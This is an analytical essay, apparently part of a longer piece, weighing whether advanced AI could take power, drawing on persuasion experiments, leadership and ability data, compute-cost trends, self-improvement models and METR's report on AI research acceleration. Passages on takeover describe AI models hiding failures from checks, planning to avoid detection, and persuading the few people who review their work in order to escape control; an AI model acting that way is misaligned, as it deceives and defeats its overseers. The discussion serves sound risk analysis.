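Someone who can influence events may not need to predict them far in advance. If errors double every two days, a plan that runs for 30 days without correction multiplies its starting error by about 33,000, while someone who corrects course every two days never lets the error more than double. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that the difficulty of long-range prediction would limit an AI's advantage as a leader, but frequent correction reduces how much long-range prediction a leader needs, so a limit on forecasting doesn't by itself limit power.

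Steering events requires conditional forecasts, though. A government considering a tax cut needs to know what would happen with and without it. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters.

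Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone deciding what to do. Suppose a bad economy makes voters reject the party in power, and the economy stays bad afterwards. A forecaster would be right to say that a bad economy is more likely if the opposition wins, although the victory doesn't cause it. Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

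An actor also needs a way to influence events, and its opponents can correct course too. AI's record on conditional questions suggests that knowing which action will work is harder for it than predicting what will happen anyway. An AI without its own money or machines would have to influence events mainly through people, so persuasion would be important.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The first large study of model size and persuasion, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), found rapidly diminishing returns. It tested 720 short messages about ten US political issues, written by 24 language models, in a survey of 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinion 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points.

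Even that figure probably overstates what a larger model would add. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the most advanced models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent messages that stayed on topic and argued for the right side. The most advanced models already did this every time, so they could not improve at it.

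A model has more chance to persuade in a conversation than in a single message because it can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.6 points, again a logarithmic return. Several other changes had larger effects, which the last column converts into compute at that rate.

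| Change | Gain in points | Increase in compute with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 | about 2 times |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | 10 times |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | about 30 times |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 | about 30 times |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.5 | about 160 times |

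Picking the best draft made a model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. The curve for model size is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive AI can become, because developers can improve persuasiveness in ways that take less compute. Among the models that companies had trained extensively themselves, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. The successful methods all put more checkable claims into the conversation, but they also tended to make those claims less accurate.

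Neither study compared chatbots with skilled people in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots moved opinion about 50% more than a human advocate did, but the advocate appeared in a video of at most a minute and couldn't reply.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a much fairer contest. Over four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 written conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The humans included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and could win up to £1,000. In three of the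 experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
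| AI | about 13.9 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it wait and kept its messages short, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Tripling the number of claims therefore added about 4 points, and across all the persuaders the effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Each additional claim adds less, but a computer can produce claims so easily that this hardly matters until readers lose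 patience.

These results contradict part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They accept that machines win at chess because they are faster than people, but say that speed is irrelevant in most other areas. In written argument, speed appears to account for most of the AI's lead. People are also not close to the limit of how persuasive someone can be in 15 minutes, at least on political opinions. The experiments tested people individually, so a team of debaters with a library of prepared answers might narrow the gap.

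### Acting against one's own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI won't greatly surpass trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Changing an opinion in a survey doesn't require acting against self-interest, and they had already dismissed a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues has the same weakness. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond what people say in surveys, but giving up a few pence for a good cause isn't a serious sacrifice, so the result doesn't refute the prediction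 as worded. The prediction would be hard to test properly in an ethical experiment, because the researchers would have to try to talk people into harming themselves.

However, the condition about self-interest offers less protection than it seems to. People who fall for a fraud believe they are helping themselves. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the laboratories that make the AI's proteins are filling an ordinary paid order, so the AI never has to persuade anyone to make a sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of workers has historically limited scams and personalised influence campaigns. An AI only as convincing as a competent swindler could talk to millions of people at once.

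Lasting control over people's opinions looks much harder. When the researchers followed up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign could time its conversations for the week before a vote, but a group that needed continuing support would have to keep repeating them.

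The experiments also paid people to take part, whereas outside an experiment an AI first needs access to an audience, and its opponents can use AI to argue back. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that most research covers public policy in Britain and the United States, so the results may not apply to a general deciding whether to obey an order or an engineer deciding whether to report a fault.

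Popular chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people a week. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies running them could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. A company with that many users wouldn't need the most persuasive model, because a small effect in each conversation could add up. An AI trying to escape human control might need to convince only the few people responsible for checking its work.

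## Do more intelligent people and species hold more power?

Presidents and chief executives are seldom the most intelligent people in their countries, and many people with exceptional test scores work for someone with lower scores. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet used this observation to argue against an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that if intelligence were enough, people with extraordinary IQs would already have solved problems others thought unsolvable and taken over the world. An AI with superhuman intelligence might likewise be useful to people without gaining power over them.

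### A human boss with AI engineers

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a more developed version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that AI systems will surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they distinguish short-term work, such as designing a bridge, from long-term work, such as leading a company for a decade. Others can evaluate short-term work once it's finished, but nobody can be confident in a long-term strategy until it has played out. They argue that returns to information processing diminish as plans get longer, because distant events are so hard to predict that a brilliant planner eventually does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb.

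Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other staffed entirely by AI. If an AI adviser suggested selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human chief executive could understand the reason and track the result. An AI chief executive would help more only if it followed strategies too complicated to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only once you work through a vast number of replies. They doubt that such strategies work outside games, or that a board would accept them on trust. Since both firms have equally good AI engineers, the second gains little from its AI chief executive. Similarly, an AI attempting a takeover would face people with powerful AI tools of their own.

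The most serious reply, a comment in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, concerns whether the human boss's AI staff would be loyal. A company that trains its AI programmers on results will reward code that works, but also code that hides its failures from the first round of checks. If the company later discovers the tampering and trains against it, it may end up with systems that never tamper, or with systems that plan further ahead to avoid detection. The second kind would need only ordinary skill at long-term planning if they had superhuman skill at short tasks. The commenter tentatively guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if training methods stayed roughly the same.

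This reply doesn't refute the claim about leadership but makes it much less reassuring, because a boss who can't check the staff's work has little control over them. A second commenter in the same discussion questions whether the claim is true. The commenter argues that chaos erases the effects of today's actions in systems that keep returning to the same range of states, such as the weather. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, and they are useful in almost any future, so someone can plan to accumulate them without predicting much else.

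### Swedish conscripts who became leaders

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence about people. For decades, nearly all Swedish men took an army test of cognitive ability at about 18. It was scored from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues matched these scores to the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
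|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

A score 0.7 standard deviations above the mean is higher than the scores of about 76% of men. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. Doctors score higher than members of parliament, and economists score higher than the heads of large firms, who earn more than three times as much as economists.

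In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had run companies. They compared the men's cognitive test scores, heights and ratings from interviews with army psychologists, who assessed traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median head of a company with more than $1.3 billion in assets scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. He was in the top 5% on a combination of the three measures, weighted by how well each predicted who would run a company. The weights were 58% for the interview rating, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height.

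He earned more than 99.9% of the population, so his pay was much more exceptional than his traits. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as men outside the leading professions, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits.

But a fairly modest median can hide a strong effect of ability, because very high scorers are rare. Adams and colleagues found that 17% of the heads of large companies were in the top 4% for cognitive ability. A man in that top group was therefore about five times as likely to run a large company as a man outside it. Most heads still came from the other 96% because that group contained far more men.

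Genes and surroundings that brothers share account for between 66% and 93% of the variation in the three traits, so some of the apparent effect of ability may come from growing up in a well-connected family.

### Ability among the highest earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used test scores and wages for 59,000 Swedish men. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Similarly, differences in prestige among doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023). The researchers think luck probably plays a major role, along with the social environment a person is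 born into (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

The levelling off may not be general, however. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) found the opposite in similar records from Finland. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test score at the 60th percentile. The average score was at the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and at the 80th for those in the top 1%, so average ability climbed faster near the top. Terviö's draft is very preliminary and doesn't establish why the countries differ. The Finnish figures include business income as well as wages, which might contribute to the difference. Even in Sweden, Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose almost linearly with their traits.

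Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able high earners are, but to know whether intelligence brings success, we need to ask how well very able people do. If luck decides who gets the few enormous salaries, the people who receive them may be no cleverer than those just below them, even though greater ability improves everyone's chances. Terviö also made this second comparison and found that average earnings rose with ability across the whole range, slightly faster near the top.

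Ordinary tests can't separate people at the top, because too many of them answer nearly everything correctly. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s, avoided this by giving a college entrance exam to children of about 12 and 13. It then followed the high scorers for decades. Even within the top 1% of mathematical ability, those with higher scores later earned more doctorates and patents and were more likely to have high incomes. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites the study as evidence that differences in ability matter as far up as anyone can reliably measure them.

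The top 1% of IQ scores covers a wide range. It starts at about 135, and a one-in-a-million score would be about 171, which is roughly as far above 135 as 135 is above average. Invention in Finland fits the same pattern. Terviö reports from another study that about 7% of men with the highest score on the army test's visual puzzles became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

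But patents and doctorates give their holders little control over other people. Extremely able people can do much better than slightly less able people at technical work without being any more likely to end up in government.

### Why a larger gap might be different

Some of the ablest people may not want power. Samuli Knüpfer, who co-wrote the Swedish study, suggested to Science Norway that many of them think the pressure and uncertainty of running a company aren't worth the money. Preference can't fully explain why more of them don't run large companies, because 18,000 men with better traits than the median large-company head had chosen careers in management. Those in lower posts outnumbered large-company heads by more than a hundred to one, so most of them missed the top job at least partly because there were too few such jobs. Neither reluctance nor a shortage of posts would necessarily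 hold back an AI that wanted power and didn't need anyone to appoint it.

Leaders can also hire people cleverer than themselves. A minister with an average score can consult economists with high ones, so the minister's own score understates the intelligence available to the government. A ruler with advanced AI wouldn't need to be clever either. The Swedish results are therefore weak evidence against a takeover by a group that uses AI, because such a group might need only money, an existing position and the willingness to follow good advice.

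The army's nine-point scale can't distinguish a good engineering student from someone like John von Neumann, because it gives a 9 to everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Reasoning tests also measure charisma and business judgement poorly, though these are abilities of the brain too. Edelman, speaking only for himself, accepted that the evidence from chief executives might be the weakest point in the essay. He added that even if cleverer bosses do better, a human boss with AI advisers might get the same benefit.

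An even larger problem is that people differ so little. In a reply to Chollet published by MIRI (2017), Yudkowsky points out that Einstein didn't have a brain 100 times the normal size or neurons that fired 10,000 times as fast. He also argues that complex mental machinery must be nearly the same in everyone, and that differences between people come mostly from small variations in how well it works. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten. Their children would usually lose the combination, so natural selection could hardly favour it.

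Yudkowsky uses Go to show that the best human isn't a guide to what is possible. No person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. Chollet therefore can't infer the limits of AI from the limits of human geniuses. But the example doesn't show that a mind far beyond the human range would gain power in proportion to its intelligence. Studies of people can't show this either, because the only available cases of such large gaps in intelligence are between species.

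### Neurons and dominance

*Complexity no Bar to AI* compares animals' behaviour with the number of neurons in their brains and bodies.

| Animal | Neurons | Gwern's impression of its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 250,000 | Flies around but plans very little |
| Mouse | 71 million | Learns tricks and solves complex mazes |
| Octopus | 500 million | Clearly more intelligent than a mouse |
| Cat | 760 million | Less good at catching mice than its neuron count suggests |
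| Human | 86 billion | Controls the planet and has visited the Moon |
| Elephant | 267 billion | Disturbingly intelligent, though its huge body uses many of its neurons |

A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but doesn't seem 284 times as intelligent. Gwern concludes that each additional neuron added less intelligence than the one before. Humans still gained enough from having more neurons to drive many other species to extinction and remake much of the Earth's surface.

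Intelligence has no unit, so the comparison is informal, and the claim that returns diminished is open to the same objection as a claim based on Elo ratings. But the example is useful because it shows that even if the sceptic is right about diminishing returns in ability, the gain in power can be enormous. Neurons alone aren't enough for power, since elephants have three times as many as people and now depend on people for protection.

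Chimpanzees are a closer comparison. Their brains differ modestly from human brains, but humans have enormously more power. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human brains, and Yudkowsky says the two species' genes are about 95% the same. Yet there are fewer than half a million chimpanzees and more than eight billion people, a ratio of at least 16,000 to one, and people decide how much forest chimpanzees have left.

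Humans' greater intelligence doesn't help them in every encounter with other animals. An unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee, and Barak and Edelman remark that intelligence can be little help in talking a dog out of a bone. But the dog's owner decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it has puppies, without having to persuade it. Human control is also incomplete, since people have failed to get rid of rats, mosquitoes and cockroaches, which survive by breeding quickly and hiding well. Humans gained power over the other apes gradually, and the apes didn't understand what was happening.

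### Culture or individual brains?

Humans have had roughly their present brains for hundreds of thousands of years, and for most of that time they probably numbered no more than a few million. They had stone tools and fire but no cities or engines. Individual intelligence has hardly changed since then, so it can't explain the later growth in human power.

Barak and Edelman attribute human power to culture. In their view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more discoveries, not because he was cleverer. By their estimate, science since the 1500s has increased the distances people can measure by a factor of a trillion. They suggest that passing on knowledge sets humans apart from chimpanzees more than individual intelligence does.

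They compare this change to a threshold in computing. A very simple machine can perform only certain kinds of calculation, but a machine above a certain level of complexity can perform any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Beyond that level, the limit is the system's total resources. If human society has passed a similar threshold, an AI might do more of what people already do without surpassing them the way people surpass apes.

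The comparison leaves out how much time and memory a task takes. Gwern imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, which might in principle work out how human civilisation functions, but a real ant dies without understanding anything about us. Even if two minds could both solve a problem eventually, the one that takes an hour has a great advantage in a conflict over the one that takes a century.

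Culture also can't fully explain human power without intelligence, since chimpanzees never built a civilisation. Chollet noted that children who grow up without human contact don't acquire normal language, and inferred that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain. Yudkowsky replied that evolution could have built brains that need other people around to develop, just as the visual parts of the brain need light in childhood. A chimpanzee raised among people still doesn't learn to write. The most plausible account is that a modest improvement in brains let humans accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge and population size then gave them most of their power.

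If humans owe their power to individual intelligence, AI's power depends on how far a single system can surpass people, and the large amount of compute needed for each step in capability is a real obstacle. If human power came mainly from accumulated knowledge and large populations, AI systems could become powerful without becoming much more capable individually. Each person needs about two decades of education, and most of what they know is lost when they die. A copy of an AI system starts with everything the original learned in training, so the number of AI systems could be limited mainly by the cost of running them.

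AI systems may also work together better than people do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of how poorly human brains combine when they can communicate only through slow speech and writing. The game suggests that groups that share ideas faster could get much more from the same number of minds, though it is a poor model of teamwork in general, since teams can build things no individual could, such as airliners.

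However, the cultural explanation also implies that people have an advantage chimpanzees never had. Chimpanzees couldn't read human books or use human weapons, but mathematicians can study an AI's proof and engineers can use software that an AI wrote. AI systems' discoveries add to human power too, as long as they remain available in a form people can understand. Copies of one system also share its blind spots, so a million copies of the Go program KataGo would all have lost to the strategy that let an amateur beat it.

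## Can copies, cheaper computing and self-improvement outrun the rising cost?

Cost limits how many copies anyone can run, and the premise that nobody can pay for many steps beyond the human level also depends on cost. But better chips and algorithms make each level of ability cheaper every year, and AI systems now do part of the research that produces those algorithms.

### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

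Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this cost fell 13-fold a year. The price of DNA sequencing fell about a quarter as fast, and the price of lithium batteries an eighteenth as fast.

Their example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam. OpenAI's o3 reached it in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents. The price fell more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Rates differ widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

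Suppose a result costs $1 million in computing today.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | $310,000 | $30,000 | 5.9 years |
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $455 | 2.7 years |
| 24.5-fold | $41,000 | $68 | 2.2 years |

The tokens for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a similar effort would cost about $3,000 in three years, which a graduate student could afford.

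If each step in capability costs ten times as much as the last, a 13-fold yearly fall in cost lets someone with a fixed budget climb about 1.1 steps a year. But the fall applies only to scores that some model has already reached, so it only lets them follow the frontier. Everyone else benefits from the lower cost too. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

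### How long spending can keep growing

Frontier companies are increasing their compute budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Revenue has helped pay for this growth. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

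Spending can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year, and the world economy produces roughly $120 trillion. At that growth rate, Anthropic's spending would pass 1% of world output in about two and a half years, after growing 30-fold. On a logarithmic curve where each tenfold increase adds one step, that would add about one and a half steps. Limits on spending, considered alone, therefore support the sceptic's premise.

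Chips and electricity have to grow along with the budget. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If each draws a kilowatt, including cooling, that shipment needs 0.8 gigawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and power stations take years to build. Training text is also scarce, and under the 2022 scaling law, developers need about three times as much of it for every tenfold increase in compute. They can get around this where a computer can check answers, because reinforcement learning then produces its own training material, but this doesn't help with tasks that require judgement.

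Computing would keep getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient even if spending stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimated that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these would multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, or tenfold every 18 months. With spending growth included, their estimate implies about a tenfold increase every year, so the end of the spending boom would slow progress by around a third. The slowdown might be worse, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

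Better-designed hardware can also increase the capacity to run agents by more than it increases raw computing power. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure accounts for memory and the speed of data transfer between chips, which often limit agents more than arithmetic does.

### A smarter system, a faster one or more of them

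A company with ten times the effective compute can train a more capable system, run the same one faster or run more copies of it. Running a copy takes far less computation than training the model. If a model needs 10²⁶ calculations to train and 4 × 10¹¹ to produce each token, the computation used for training could instead generate 250 trillion tokens, enough to keep about 800,000 copies writing ten tokens a second for a year. The real number would be lower, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly two billion agents could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

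Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to put an exchange rate on the choice. It suggests that one tenfold increase could buy all of the following at once:

- three times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a rise of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability, measured against the people in a given profession

Three times as many copies running at 1.25 times the speed do 3.75 times the work. That leaves a factor of about 2.7 from the tenfold increase for improving quality, which is less than half of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

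The figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes partly from exams that people also take. On these exams, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. In competitive programming, o1 improved on o1-preview by a similar amount, as did o3 on o1. Redwood Research calls the estimate speculative and attaches "huge error bars".

The post then describes a hypothetical company whose AI has just become able to do all of its AI research. The company has the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, each nearly as good as the best human and working 50 times as fast, so together they do the work of a million people. Redwood Research's median guess is that the first year would then bring six tenfold increases in effective compute. At its exchange rate, the company would end the year with 20 million researchers working 200 times as fast as people and about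 six standard deviations better than the best human. For comparison, the best person in a profession of two million is about five standard deviations above the median.

So even with logarithmic returns to ability, six steps would produce a workforce equal to four billion people. The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that ability stays valuable so far above the human range. The best AI researchers are worth much more than average ones, which suggests that returns to ability continue up to the top of the human range. But Redwood Research accepts that returns could diminish sharply a little beyond that.

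Quantity can also be a poor substitute for quality. More than 50,000 people took part in the game against Kasparov that Yudkowsky uses to make this point. If they had each made an independent attempt and a perfect judge had picked the best move, each tenfold increase in players would have added 400 Elo points. The crowd would have gained nearly 1,900 points, enough to lift a typical club player far above any human champion. They voted instead, and voting picks the most popular move even when a few players can see a much better one. Metaculus likewise found that a team of all 274 of its forecasting bots did far worse than the best ten.

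Copies are therefore most useful when there is a reliable way to recognise a good answer. If a million copies look for a proof, only one has to succeed, because a computer can check the proof, but there may be no way to choose among a million plans for a company's strategy. Running an AI faster doesn't create this problem, although it can't shorten the wait for an experiment.

### Naam's and Felten's models of self-improvement

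A developer gets much further if the AI it has already paid for lowers the cost of the next improvement. The dispute is about whether each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner.

Felten thought self-improvement would barely outpace the rising difficulty of further gains. In his series for Princeton CITP, he pointed out that exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account at 1% interest, and that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human life. In his equation, intelligence grows like *T* log *T* over time *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence *I* of 10 units and improves at log₁₀ *I* units a year. At first it gains one unit a year. By 1,000 units it is a hundred times as intelligent but gains only three units a year. Getting there takes about 395 years, compared with 990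 if it had never sped up.

Naam's model assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Under that assumption, each machine designs a less able successor only if it has to start from nothing each time. If it can build on its earlier research, and its research speed is proportional to its intelligence, the result is different. Reaching twice the intelligence takes four times as much total research, but the machine works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the one before, so intelligence grows linearly rather than stalling or exploding.

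### The modern condition

Recent models replace intelligence with something easier to measure. Let *E* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. If

$$E = R^{\,r}$$

then each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency *r* times. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the speed of research, so

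$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

The numerator is how much more research the next doubling needs, and the denominator is how much faster the AI does that research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. This can happen without new chips, which is why people call it a software intelligence explosion. It resembles Yudkowsky's prompt neutrons because no step has to wait for a factory.

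In Naam's square law, *r* is 0.5, and Felten's equation gives only slightly faster growth. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, based on rough records of how algorithms improved as research effort grew. The table assumes the first doubling of efficiency takes a month.

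| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (low estimate) | 2.8 times as long | about 1,500 years |
| 0.5 (Naam's square law) | twice as long | 85 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 (median estimate) | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 (high estimate) | 39% shorter | 2.5 months |

The estimates range from near-stagnation to a thousandfold gain within a few months. In the median estimate, self-improvement speeds up only slightly, so growth is close to a steady exponential. Davidson and Houlden thought this feedback loop had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten.

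A thousandfold gain in efficiency is only three tenfold steps on a logarithmic curve. At Redwood Research's conversion rate, it would mean 27 times as many copies, twice the speed and 3.6 standard deviations of ability. Even if the sceptic is right that each step takes ten times as much compute as the last, AI could still advance three steps within a year.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that sustained acceleration in growth is an extraordinary claim and lacks the strong evidence it needs. He adds that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, that growth eventually meets physical limits, and that measured ability has risen far more slowly than the computing power used to achieve it.

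The argument that ideas are getting harder to find uses the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. Yet *r* could still be high for chips, because their density rose as roughly the fifth power of the number of researchers. Human researchers designed the chips, and their number grew slowly, so chip density didn't explode. Software might have a much lower *r*. But finding that progress takes more and more research effort doesn't tell us whether *r* is above or below 1, since *r* already allows for ideas getting harder to find.

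Physical limits will certainly end any such growth, but they matter to the argument about takeover only if they end it before AI is well past human ability. The slow rise of measured ability depends on the choice of scale, as does the straight line of Elo ratings.

Bottlenecks are the most serious objection. The formula treats research effort as thinking, but AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens. If the stock of chips were fixed, a million brilliant researchers would have to share it for their experiments. They could choose experiments better, run smaller ones and waste fewer, which might make a large difference at first. But if progress needs tests at full scale, those tests will limit how fast AI research can go, as laboratory work does in drug development. Thorstad's call for evidence is also fair, and until 2026 there was hardly any from inside an AI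 company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest evidence so far is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

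Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, scores would be rising about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, rather than 1.9 times.

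METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which is the most important finding for the question of cost. The index behaves like an Elo rating, so equal gains in points correspond to equal multiples of effective compute. If a year of progress used to be equivalent to a tenfold increase, the past year was equivalent to nearly a hundredfold increase. Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

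Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

But outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The scores cover tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how they relate to broader ability. People also remain essential, since METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

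A doubling of speed isn't evidence of an explosion either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links:

1. Higher scores give a company more research labour.
2. More labour adds to total research effort.
3. More effort produces higher scores.

Davidson thinks the assessment greatly strengthens the case for the first link, because a moderate rise in scores brought a large increase in useful labour. On the second, it rules out only the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labour is useless without extra compute. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always thought more plausible. On the third, he thinks the gains from reinforcement learning suggest that research effort produces more progress than he had thought, though only a little more if AI's own labour caused most of the acceleration. He is now moderately more confident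 in an intelligence explosion but regards it as "far from inevitable".

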